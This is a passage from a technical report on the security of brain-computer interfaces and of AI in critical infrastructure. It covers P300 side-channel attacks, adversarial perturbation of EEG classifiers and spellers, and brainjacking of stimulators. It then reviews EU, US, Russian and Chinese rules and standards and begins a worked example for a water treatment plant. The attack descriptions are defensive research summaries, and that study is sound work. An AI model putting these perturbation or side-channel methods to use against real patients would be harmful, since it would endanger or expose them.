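In a hypothetical system, a brain implant lets a paralysed man control a robotic arm on his wheelchair. Electrodes in his brain pick up the activity that accompanies an intended movement. An amplifier strengthens the signal and a radio sends it to a tablet, where a neural network turns it into commands for the arm. When the arm touches something, the implant stimulates his brain so that he feels the contact. The manufacturer updates the software over the internet.

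| Part | Asset | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | A clear signal from the right neurons | Tissue grows over them and the arm stops responding |
| Amplifier | Its gain and filter settings | A wrong setting distorts everything the network receives |
| Radio link | Brain recordings and commands on their way | Someone copies, alters or blocks them |
| Tablet | Logins, settings and stored recordings | A thief or malware changes the settings or steals the recordings |
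| Decoding network | Weights and calibration data | The arm spills a hot drink on its user |
| Commands and stimulation | Limits on speed and electric current | The arm hits him, or the current causes pain or a seizure |
| Update service | The key that signs new software | One malicious update reaches every patient |

A bad update is especially serious because it may be hard to reverse. *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, an analysis from Yale by Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025), notes that most medical devices are outside the body or easy to reset, but a disabled brain implant may require surgery.

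Many of the weaknesses in these devices are ordinary software flaws. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces*, reports that an earlier project found over 300 vulnerabilities in BCI software in 2022. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, warn that an attacker could also target the hardware, by tampering with a device before delivery or disturbing its electronics with a pulse from up to about a metre away. They recommend giving each device its own digital credential so that a tablet can recognise a counterfeit.

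### What a headset can reveal

Cheaper BCIs use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. About 300 milliseconds after a person sees something that matters to them, the voltage typically rises briefly. Researchers call this response the P300.

*On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Martinovic, Davies and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a malicious app could use the P300 to learn private facts. Twenty-eight computer science students wore a gaming headset with 14 electrodes. In tests of about 90 seconds, a screen flashed digits, bank cards, maps, faces or months, and a program ranked the images by the brain's response to each.

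The program's first guess at the first digit of a PIN was right for about 20% of participants, compared with 10% by chance. Its first guess was right for about 30% of participants for the area where they lived and almost 60% for their month of birth. The best method reduced uncertainty, measured as entropy, by roughly 15% to 40%. For a single digit, a 15% reduction leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely digits instead of ten.

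The conditions favoured the attacker. Participants sat still, memorised a made-up PIN and knew they would have to enter its first digit. In the location test, they counted how often their own area appeared. An early version with bank logos failed because people recognised all the banks. Lange, Massart and colleagues later confirmed in *Side-Channel Attacks Against the Human Brain* that an attacker could recover part of a PIN, but they found full recovery difficult.

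The headset gave every app unrestricted access to the raw signal. A manufacturer can reduce the security risk of this access by giving a game only the commands it needs, such as "left" or "right", although this would prevent developers from building new uses for the signal.

Stored recordings are a longer-lasting problem because they can become more revealing as decoding improves. Bagley and colleagues cite a study that distinguished over fifty kinds of mental process in brain scans other researchers had archived for unrelated purposes. They advise owners to base retention periods on what future software might extract from the recordings. Encryption may not protect recordings permanently, since a thief can keep encrypted copies until a quantum computer can break older encryption methods.

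Brain signals also make questionable passwords because people cannot replace their brains if the signals are stolen. Tapal and Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, altered EEG recordings to fool systems that identify people by their brain activity, using programs that required no knowledge of how the systems worked. In tests on six public datasets, the risk varied greatly with the identification method and with what people were doing during the recording, such as resting or imagining hand movements.

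### Manipulated brain signals

Most research on evasion attacks against BCIs uses stored recordings. In *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, Zhang and Wu (2019) made small changes to recordings from 33 people, assuming that an attacker could alter the signal between the headset and the network. The table gives results for EEGNet, one of the three networks they tested, trained separately on each person's own recordings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each category.

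| Task | People | No attack | Random noise | Attack with known weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect which image a person is looking for | 8 | 79.2% | 79.0% | 22.0% |
| Detect that a person noticed an error | 16 | 75.1% | 74.4% | 25.2% |
| Identify one of four imagined movements | 9 | 67.0% | 65.5% | 15.7% |

Random noise of the same size had little effect. In another test, the attacker did not know the weights but had bought the same system and trained a substitute model on its outputs. With a substitute of the same design, balanced accuracy on the first task fell from 71.8% to 41.9%. Substitutes of other designs were usually less effective.

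This attack was hard to carry out on a live signal because the attacker needed the complete recording before calculating the change. The survey *EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (2020) describes later work that removed this requirement by using one prepared pattern for many signals.

In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) attacked spellers, which let severely paralysed people write, by adding prepared patterns to the brain signals. One kind of speller flashes the rows and columns of a 36-character grid in turn and detects the P300 that follows flashes of the user's chosen character. In recordings from two people, the attack replaced the user's character with the attacker's more than 90% of the time on average. It also worked on recordings from eight people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. The added pattern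 had less than a hundredth of the signal's power.

The other speller gives each character its own flicker frequency. The researchers attacked recordings from the eight people, out of 35, for whom the speller normally worked best. The attack succeeded 70% to 100% of the time for six of them and less often for the other two.

Flashing the rows and columns more times normally makes the first kind of speller more accurate, but it also helped the attacker, who could add the pattern at every repeat. A carer should therefore confirm important messages, such as consent to an operation, in another way, such as by an eye movement.

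Developers increasingly build private EEG systems on public networks trained on large collections of recordings. Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, prepared attacks on such public networks and used those attacks against private versions they never queried. They needed 20 labelled recordings per category. Across 36 combinations of task, network and training method, balanced accuracy fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points. The average loss was 31.8 points when developers had added only a new final layer, and 14.0 when they had retrained the whole network.

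The six fully retrained seizure detectors lost between 3 and 22 points. Even the smaller losses could matter to a patient, but the attacker in the test had the correct label for every recording and could alter the recordings digitally. A real attacker might have neither advantage. Retraining the whole network is still a sensible precaution if the developer has enough data.

A network's design may also help it resist attacks. In *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, Chowdhury and Hossain (2026) report that their small network resisted gradient attacks better than three standard networks on two EEG datasets. Developers should still test it with adaptive attacks.

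*NERVE Attacks* (2026), a preprint by Madhavapeddy, Zahra Tarkhani and three other researchers, covers more of the device. It describes 17 new attacks, including forged signals, replayed recordings and backdoors. The researchers also found that generative AI makes such attacks easier for people without expertise.

The experiments on stored recordings leave out the user's reaction. Someone who sees a robotic arm moving the wrong way may try to correct it, which changes the brain signal the attacker is trying to manipulate. This could weaken the attack or make the arm's movements more erratic.

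### Attacks on stimulators

"Brainjacking" means taking unauthorised control of a brain implant. Many people with Parkinson's disease have deep brain stimulators, which send regular pulses through electrodes to reduce symptoms such as tremor. An attacker who could change the settings might stop the treatment, cause unwanted movements or run down the battery.

*Eight Reasons to Prioritize Brain-Computer Interface Cybersecurity* describes eight patterns of malicious stimulation or inhibition and tests them in a computer simulation. The simulation used 276 neurons to represent part of a mouse's visual cortex as the mouse followed a path through a maze. The researchers took the connections between these neurons from an artificial neural network they had trained to find the exit.

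The researchers measured how much each attack reduced the number of nerve impulses. Stimulating and inhibiting neurons at random reduced it by almost 12% in the first five positions of the maze, and blocking a group of neurons reduced it by almost 5%. Stimulating neurons one after another had the largest effect in the last five positions, a reduction of about 9%.

These percentages are weak evidence of what would happen to a patient. The simulated attacker could control each of 200 neurons individually, while the stimulating devices in a survey that Schroder and colleagues reproduce have only 4 to 32 channels. The researchers who simulated the attacks ran the random one only once. They suggest that attacks might recreate the effects of epilepsy or Alzheimer's disease, but counting impulses in 276 model neurons cannot establish this. They call for tests on realistic networks and in living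 animals.

Schroder and colleagues cite laboratory attacks on medical devices, including the remote takeover of an insulin pump in 2011, but no confirmed attack on a patient's brain implant. Attackers have also harmed people's nervous systems without using implants. The Iranian news agency Mehr reports that in November 2007 and March 2008, attackers put animated images on epilepsy websites and caused severe seizures in sensitive visitors.

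As with attacks on plant networks, the lack of a known case proves little, because a malicious change could look like a symptom of the disease or a faulty electrode. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) finds that studies of these devices are small, sometimes include the same patients and have incomplete long-term follow-up. If 20 people each use an implant for a year without a particular complication, its true rate could still be as high as 14% a year, at 95% confidence.

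An attacker may also harm patients without reaching an implant. Ransomware on a clinic's computers could prevent staff from adjusting stimulators. Bagley and colleagues cite over 4,700 confirmed ransomware attacks across all sectors from January to September 2025, so this route deserves at least as much attention as brainjacking.

### When the patient is part of the system

In the imaginary BCI, the patient supplies the input, feels the stimulation and suffers any harm. He also learns to produce signals that the network decodes well, so an update that improves average accuracy could make the arm harder for him to use until he adapts. Engineers should test new weights with the patient as well as on recordings, and keep the old weights available.

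Patients may also change the settings themselves, perhaps to relieve pain. Blocking every such change as an attack would take away patients' control over their own treatment. A safer design lets them choose among programs that a doctor has approved.

An independent trip needs a different design from the pressure switch on a pump, because switching everything off may be dangerous. One option is a circuit that limits the electric charge in each pulse:

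charge = current × pulse length

A pulse of 2 milliamperes lasting 100 microseconds delivers 0.2 microcoulombs of charge. If a simple circuit blocks any pulse above 0.3 microcoulombs, a hacked program cannot double the current at that pulse length. It could still send pulses too often or stop them, so the circuit should also limit their rate and return to a fixed program if the main software fails. However, a doctor may not be able to raise the charge limit later if the patient needs more stimulation.

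Access control can conflict with emergency care. A doctor may need to change an unconscious patient's stimulator while the patient's usual clinic is closed. Giving every hospital the same emergency code would solve this but would be hard to keep secret. If 5,000 hospitals hold the code and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

A better compromise is emergency access that requires a device to touch the skin over the implant, can only switch the implant to a safe program, and records each use. This would keep out remote attackers, though someone within reach of the patient could still misuse it.

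### Small batteries and long lives

Encryption uses power, and an implant has little to spare because it must not overheat the surrounding tissue. The survey in the Yale analysis uses a safety limit of 15 milliwatts. It lists seven earlier devices without encryption. It identifies three of them only by a researcher's name, so those three were probably laboratory designs. An eighth device, HALO, could encrypt data within the limit.

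The cost depends on how much data an implant sends:

data rate = channels × samples per second × bits per sample

The Medtronic device in the survey records 4 channels at 250 samples a second and 10 bits per sample, which produces 10,000 bits a second. The Neuralink device records 3,072 channels at 18,600 samples a second and 10 bits per sample, which produces about 571 million bits a second. If encryption used 10 picojoules per bit, the Medtronic device would need 0.0001 milliwatts for it and the Neuralink device 5.7 milliwatts, more than a third of the limit. An implant that sends only the decoded movement needs far less power and reveals less about its user, but doctors lose detail that could help them find a fault.

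Encryption alone does not prove who sent a command or prevent someone from replaying an old one, so stimulation commands also need an authentication code and a counter. These commands are short, so protecting them takes much less power than encrypting every recording.

An implant can also outlive its manufacturer's support. According to Schroder and colleagues, BCIs are meant to run for 12 to 15 years without physical access. Suppose the manufacturer supports one for only 8 of 15 years, and researchers find a serious flaw in that model once every ten years on average. The chance of at least one such flaw during the seven unsupported years is

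1 − e^(−7/10) ≈ 50%.

Before the operation, the hospital should ask who will provide updates and spare parts if the manufacturer closes. An agreement could place the software and signing keys with a trustee, who would then have to protect them. Tu proposes a framework for monitoring patients from before the operation until the end of use, and treats the loss of functions they depend on as a safety matter.

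### The Yale recommendations

Schroder and colleagues base their advice on an average patient with a modern wireless implant. They consider physical attacks less likely than remote ones and expect most attackers to be low-skilled opportunists, although a prominent person would face more targeted attacks. The table summarises their recommendations and adds a difficulty that remains with each.

| Area | Recommendation | What remains difficult |
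|---|---|---|
| Updates | Install without surgery, check the file at every stage and restore the old version if an update fails | A stolen signing key makes a malicious update look genuine |
| Logins | Separate permission to read data from permission to change settings, and let patients reset logins | An unconscious patient cannot approve a doctor's access |
| Connections | Let patients switch wireless connections off and remove old devices | The clinic may not notice a fault while the implant is offline |
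| Encryption | Encrypt everything that leaves the implant | Malware on the tablet can read the data after decryption |
| Manipulated signals | Use adversarial training, and stop automatic decisions if a monitor detects an attack | Stopping may interrupt treatment |

The advice on updates and logins is the best supported, because these protections work against many kinds of attack. The advice to stop automatic decisions suits a speller, which can ask the user to repeat a letter, better than an implant that must respond to a seizure within seconds. The analysis gives no probabilities, so a manufacturer cannot use it alone to decide which measure to fund first.

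### Headsets for drivers and operators

Other critical systems can use EEG headsets. Martinovic and colleagues mention research that used EEG to estimate drivers' drowsiness and air-traffic controllers' mental workload. The remote operator of the forwarders could wear an EEG headset, and the company could stop the fleet if the operator seemed to be falling asleep.

False alarms could quickly make the headset unpopular. Suppose it estimates alertness every ten seconds, or 2,880 times in an eight-hour shift. Suppose also that the operator is drowsy 1% of the time, and that the headset detects 90% of drowsy moments but wrongly flags 1% of alert moments as drowsy. It would give about 26 correct alarms and 29 false ones per shift.

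Martinovic and colleagues point out that facial movements give a stronger signal than brain activity on the gaming headset they used. A drowsiness detector that uses such a headset might therefore have learned to recognise yawns rather than brain activity, and might fail with an operator who falls asleep without yawning.

An attacker could make a drowsy operator appear alert, or stop the fleet by making an alert one appear drowsy. Cong and colleagues cite a 2019 study that manipulated EEG networks that output a quantity, such as a drowsiness score, instead of a category. The company should therefore add a check that does not use the headset. For example, a light could come on at irregular intervals, and the forwarders could stop if the operator does not press a button in response.

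Workers may find it hard to refuse a headset their employer wants them to wear, and the raw recordings could later reveal information about their health. The company can reduce the privacy risk by calculating the score on the headset and deleting the signal immediately, though it then cannot investigate disputed alarms.

Schroder and colleagues also warn that an attack on widely used BCIs could incapacitate people who run critical infrastructure. Such an attack would only work if many of those people used devices that can affect their brains. A headset that only records cannot stimulate its wearer, so its main risks are false readings and stolen data.

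### Rules for devices and neural data

The United States puts BCI implants in Class III, its highest risk class for medical devices. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) explains that Congress added cybersecurity requirements in December 2022 as section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. They apply to "cyber devices", which are broadly devices with software that can connect to the internet. A manufacturer that seeks permission to sell one must:

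- plan how to find and fix vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, including a way to provide updates;
- supply a list of the software components.

The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the assurance must cover "related systems" as well as the device, so assessing only the imaginary implant's electrodes and radio would be incomplete. The required software list would include the library that runs the decoding network, but not necessarily the recordings used to train it. A hospital should therefore ask about the recordings separately.

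The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its latest guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, on 3 February 2026, replacing the version of June 2025. The guidance treats hospital networks and update servers as parts of the medical device system. It also covers applications to test experimental devices on people, which matters for BCIs because many are still in trials. The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must comply with section 524B. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reports that the revisions align the guidance with new US quality rules, which took effect on 2 February and incorporate ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management of medical devices.

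According to Schroder and colleagues, the European Union puts medical BCIs in its highest risk class if they can stimulate or influence the brain, and in a lower one if they only monitor it. The distinction reflects the danger of electric current but can understate the risk of a BCI speller, which only monitors the brain but could misreport a patient's decision about treatment. China's science ministry published ethics guidelines for BCI research in 2024.

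Rules on neural data are less developed. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, so Shenderyuk-Zhidkov and colleagues were too sweeping when they wrote in 2025 that there was no "neural law" yet. UNESCO appointed 24 experts in April 2024 to prepare a global standard, and adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. The recommendation does not bind governments as a treaty would, so hospitals and employers still need contracts that say who may use the recordings, for what purpose, and when the recordings must be deleted.

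## Laws and standards that require an assessment

Three European laws could apply when a waterworks buys the neural network for its pumps. The Cyber Resilience Act binds the supplier, the NIS2 Directive binds the waterworks through national laws, and the AI Act binds both but places most of the duties on the supplier. Technical standards describe the assessment in more detail, but they are usually voluntary unless a law, regulator or customer requires them.

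### The AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including safety components in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the protection must cover poisoned data, corrupted pre-trained models, manipulated inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The provider must meet these requirements. A provider is the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, so a waterworks that trains its own neural network is also a provider.

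Whether the pump network is high-risk depends on whether it counts as a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined that term in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A network that stops the pump at high pressure clearly qualifies. One that only predicts bearing wear probably does not, because the preamble excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as efficiency or performance. It could still qualify if a missed warning would endanger people, for example by leaving a hospital without water.

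The provider decides the intended purpose, which gives suppliers a reason to market a safety network as a maintenance tool. The European Commission's classification guidelines might limit this, but they were still a draft in July, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

For the infrastructure uses in Annex III, providers check their own compliance without an outside body. They document it in a technical file with the risk assessment, test reports and security measures, and authorities can demand this file. Providers must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The waterworks has to follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the network and keep its logs for at least six months.

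The omnibus postponed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake this for a general pause. But the postponement also extends an exception. A supplier that lawfully sells one copy of a network before the duties begin can keep selling identical copies without meeting those duties. A significant change to the design ends the exception, so a supplier has a reason to keep an old design even when a change would make it safer. The preamble's explanation of the exception does not mention retraining, which could matter a great deal for a network that learns from each plant's readings.

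The forwarder is machinery, which the omnibus moved out of the group of products to which the AI Act applies in full. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. The manufacturer has to assess the product's cybersecurity risks, keep the assessment in its technical documentation and fix vulnerabilities during a support period, normally at least five years. If attackers exploit a vulnerability in the product, the manufacturer must send a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours. The act does not cover medical devices, which have their own rules.

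Work done to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act may also count towards the AI Act. If a high-risk AI system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, the law treats it as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. The system must still meet the accuracy and robustness parts of Article 15, so a secure neural network that monitors pumps could still violate the AI Act if it misses half of all failing bearings.

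NIS2 covers organisations rather than products. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and drinking water. They must manage risks to all the computer systems they use to provide their services, including intruders, equipment failure and floods. Required measures include risk analysis, backups, incident handling and checks on suppliers. Managers must approve the measures and can be liable for failures. Inspectors can ask for the written policies and for proof that staff follow them, such as audit results.

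The pump network belongs in the NIS2 assessment because it is part of the waterworks' computer systems, although NIS2 has no separate test for neural networks. This holds even if the network only predicts wear and is not subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties.

| European rule | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses in Annex III | Providers, with some duties for operators | 2 December 2027 |
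| AI Act, safety components in products such as medical devices | Mainly manufacturers | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements for machinery | Manufacturers | By 2 August 2028, once the Commission has written them |
| AI Act, older high-risk systems for public authorities | Providers and operators | 2 August 2030 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | Manufacturers | 11 December 2027 |
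| NIS2 | Operators, through national law | Countries had to pass their laws by 17 October 2024 |

The row on public authorities limits the exception for older designs, so a town that runs its waterworks as a public authority can't rely on the exception indefinitely. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also includes this row.

### The unfinished European standard

Article 15 does not define "appropriate". The Commission expects providers to rely on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at its request. As the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, once it approves such a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, manufacturers who follow the standard automatically count as complying with the corresponding law. Manufacturers may use other methods, but they must show that these meet the law.

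The standard for Article 15's cybersecurity duties is still a draft. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the provider first describes the system's circumstances and assets, then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant and selects measures. For each main type of attack, the draft groups the measures under five aims: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The provider then tests the system and must consider how much an attacker would know about it.

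The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is good enough, but its clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which leaves little room for separate limits for water pumps, exam software and border checks. A provider who cannot reasonably use a particular technique may choose another and justify the choice in the documentation. The draft also leaves ordinary computer security to other standards, so following it would not protect the pump network from an attacker with a stolen password.

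The draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its due date. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish it on 12 January 2027, but it will have no legal effect until the Commission cites it. Its companion, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was also a draft in May. Providers who start work now will have to guess some of the final wording, though their tests will probably still be useful.

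### Two standards that companies can use now

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is already available and contains 13 principles covering the stages from design to disposal. It divides the work among developers, system operators and "data custodians", who control access to data. The pump network's supplier would be the developer, and the waterworks would be both the system operator and the custodian of its own sensor records. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It is voluntary, although a buyer can make it part of a contract.

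Provision 5.1.3-1 requires developers and operators to analyse threats and manage the risks. It recommends that they review the analysis regularly and include attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. Another provision requires them to repeat the work when someone introduces or changes a setting. For example, if the waterworks lowers its warning threshold from 0.6 to 0.5, it has to reconsider the risk of false alarms.

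Provision 5.1.3-1 gives three attacks as examples, and two of them concern the secrecy of training data, which matters little for the pump. The examples do not include a falsified vibration reading, though a separate provision requires designs that withstand adversarial attacks. An assessor who used the examples as a checklist could spend weeks on privacy and miss the attack that breaks the pump. The operator may also consider cost and its own risk tolerance when choosing protections, so two waterworks with identical findings can both comply with very different measures.

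Provision 5.2.4-1.2 is easier to check. It requires developers to release cryptographic hashes of the model components they give to others, so the waterworks can check the weights file it downloads against the supplier's hash. But if the supplier publishes the hash on the same server as the file, an intruder can replace both, and the provision does not require a separate channel. The waterworks should therefore get the hash through a different channel or ask for a signed file.

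ETSI also requires security testing before release and before use, but it only recommends that the testers be independent, so a waterworks that wants independent testing has to ask for it.

ISO/IEC's *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (ISO/IEC 27090), published on 14 October 2026, is voluntary guidance for any organisation that develops or uses AI. According to ISO27001security's review, *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page each on how the attack works, what it could do, and how to detect and limit it. The review also criticises the standard for largely disregarding accidents, design flaws and insiders. This is a serious gap for a critical system. The waterworks, for example, could follow all of the guidance and still miss a failing bearing because of a new impeller.

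### American drafts and a change of name

The two most relevant American documents are voluntary and unfinished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The framework divides security work into six functions, which are govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The draft lists AI-specific considerations under each function but does not prescribe any particular evidence. An organisation that already uses the framework can use these lists to add neural networks to its existing plan.

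Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. Its project page still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The December 2025 text was only a preliminary draft, and an "initial public draft" has to come before any final version.

That page is now titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which has replaced "artificial intelligence" in most of the page's text, so generative AI is called "Generative SI". The draft it links to still uses "AI", and the project's subject has not changed. A plant owner searching American government pages should try both terms, and should not read the new one as a claim about how capable a system is.

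The April 2026 concept note by Sheh and Stanley proposes a second profile, for critical infrastructure. One of its examples, similar to the pump network, is a plant monitor that resists manipulated inputs and checks whether conditions are still within the range in which engineers verified it. The profile should also help operators communicate such requirements to their suppliers. So far NIST has published only a two-page plan, and *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* invites interested organisations to join a mailing list. Owners who need practical advice now will find more in the December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology.

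### Russia and China

In Russia, Order No. 117 of the security regulator FSTEC sets binding rules for AI in government systems. Issued in April 2025, it applies from 1 March 2026 to the information systems of state bodies, state enterprises and state institutions. These organisations must protect an AI system's datasets, models and parameters from unauthorised access and manipulation. If staff type questions to a language model, the operator must define permitted question templates or topics and check that users keep to them. The operator must also set its own statistical criteria for identifying unreliable answers.

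Law No. 187-FZ, passed in 2017, requires owners of critical infrastructure to sort their computer systems into three categories by the harm a failure could cause. The highest category includes, for example, systems whose failure could harm more than 500 people. FSTEC's Order No. 239 requires a threat analysis and a set of protective measures that depends on the category. The order covers computer systems in general, but FSTEC's public threat database includes the poisoning, evasion and replacement of machine-learning models, so an assessor has grounds to include these threats.

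China also regulates infrastructure and AI mostly through separate rules. Since September 2021, operators of critical information infrastructure have had to test their security and assess their risks at least once a year and correct the problems they find. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI, which calls for better risk monitoring and assessment but does not specify a method for operators to use.

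China's rules for generative AI are more specific, but they apply to companies that offer such services to the public, so they would not cover a maintenance assistant used only by a waterworks' own staff. To pass the tests in a 2024 technical document for these services, at least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable, and it must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. A national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025. These tests mainly concern prohibited content, not physical safety.

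### Cars, aircraft and functional safety

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in the safety-related functions of cars. It extends two older standards, one on faulty equipment and another on systems that work as designed but misjudge a situation. The manufacturer has to build an assurance argument, which consists of a safety claim, the evidence for it, and the reasons that evidence is sufficient. For a claim that a car detects pedestrians in rain, the evidence might be 50,000 test images. The manufacturer would then have to explain why those images represent the rain in which customers drive. Another company can challenge that explanation, whereas an accuracy figure alone would give it no reasoning to examine.

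In aviation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, has a narrower scope. The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It will not apply above assurance level C, the level for failures with "major" effects, so it excludes functions whose failure could have hazardous or catastrophic effects. It also excludes information security, for which EUROCAE is preparing a separate report. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the target date has since moved from June to the end of December 2026.

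For other industries, ISO and IEC are turning the guidance in ISO/IEC TR 5469 into requirements, as TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, existing functional-safety standards do not fully address AI. ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems* was first planned as a single document that included the effect of security threats on safety. In May 2024 the committee replaced that project with three parts. The summary of Part 1 in DIN's *Functional safety and AI systems* no longer mentions security, so engineers should expect to need a separate security assessment even when the requirements are finished.

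| Document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published in December 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published on 14 October 2026 |
| EU cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282 | Draft, with publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft; NIST is reviewing comments |
| US profile for critical infrastructure | Concept note of April 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024; ISO (2026) registered proposals for a two-part version in February |
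| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft; EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a target of 31 December 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In preparation; comments on the draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026 |

### The dispute over numerical limits

Most of these rules prescribe a process and let the company decide what result is acceptable. If one supplier's network misses one failing bearing in 20 and another's misses one in 2,000, both suppliers can still list the same threats, run the same tests and record that they accept the remaining risk. An inspector who checks only whether the files are complete would pass both. The paperwork also costs money that a small waterworks might better spend on a pressure switch.

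Supporters of process rules reply that nobody can write one limit for every use. ISO/PAS 8800 requires an argument for each project on the grounds that applications vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk.

They have a strong case where attacks are concerned. A better attack lowered MeanSparse's score on RobustBench by about two percentage points. A legal minimum between the old and new scores would have approved the network before that attack and banned it afterwards, although the network had not changed. The law would also have to say how much an attacker may alter the input. Suppliers would then train their networks for that exact test, and the patterned jacket, which the test would not cover, would still work.

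A process can also reveal problems that no score would show, such as a forgotten modem on the forwarder.

The case is much weaker for ordinary failures and conventional safeguards, which engineers have measured for decades. A regulator could require that a pressure switch fail on no more than 1% of demands, whatever network controls the pump. It could also limit the harm a network can cause, as the aviation draft does by excluding the most dangerous functions. China's pass marks show that authorities can set numerical limits for neural networks too, but a 90% pass rate would be far too low for a machine that has to brake for people.

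There is little direct evidence on whether the new process rules reduce incidents. The EU's high-risk duties have not begun, and most of the standards are drafts or only recently published. The rules will probably help most at companies where nobody has looked at the risks. Such companies may be common, since few in the survey that Raff and colleagues cite were ready to assign staff to the problem. The rules will help less where a company already tests its networks and only has to describe the tests in a new format.

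Regulators could make the process rules more useful without setting one limit for all systems. Article 15 of the EU AI Act already requires providers to state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions. Regulators could also require them to state which attacks they tried, how far they altered the inputs, how many attempts they allowed and how often the network failed. A waterworks can require the same information in its next contract and set its own limit on how many faulty bearings the network may miss.

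## A worked assessment for a water treatment plant

This example plant is invented, and its risks and costs are illustrative. It adds sodium hypochlorite, a chlorine solution, to a town's drinking water to kill germs. A neural network monitors the plant's sensor data and stops the dosing when it detects an anomaly. If the network misses an overdose, an independent trip cuts power to the dosing pump. The owner wants to know whether this protection is good enough and what to improve first.

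Dangerous changes to dosing have happened at real plants. CyOTE (2025), a programme at the Idaho National Laboratory, reports that an intruder at a plant in Oldsmar, Florida, raised the sodium hydroxide setting from 100 to 11,100 parts per million in 2021. The plant had other alarms, and the change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the water supply. Mistakes can also cause overdoses. Control Global's *Water control system cyber incidents are more frequent and impactful* describes a Massachusetts wastewater utility that kept adding sodium hydroxide in 2007 because someone had left a controller in manual mode after maintenance. An alarm sounded, but it was not wired to stop the dosing.

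### Equipment and data from SWaT

The invented plant's equipment is based on SWaT, the water treatment testbed in Singapore used in several of the anomaly detector studies. According to *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, a description by its operator, iTrust, the testbed opened in March 2015 and treats about 19 litres a minute in six stages. Allen-Bradley controllers run the stages, and a supervisory computer can override them.

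Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, list 51 sensors and actuators. These parts matter most here:

| Part | Function in SWaT | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| P-205 | Pumps sodium hypochlorite into the water in stage 2 | The pump that could cause an overdose |
| AIT-203 | Measures how strongly the water oxidises, which rises with chlorine | An input to the neural network |
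| FIT-201 | Measures the water flow that sets the dosing | An input to the neural network |
| Historian | Stores one reading a second from each device | The source of retraining data |
| Trip | Added for this example | A separate chlorine sensor and a relay that cuts the power to P-205 |

SWaT destroys leftover chlorine in stage 4 to protect its membranes. The invented plant has no such stage, so a chlorine overdose would reach the town.

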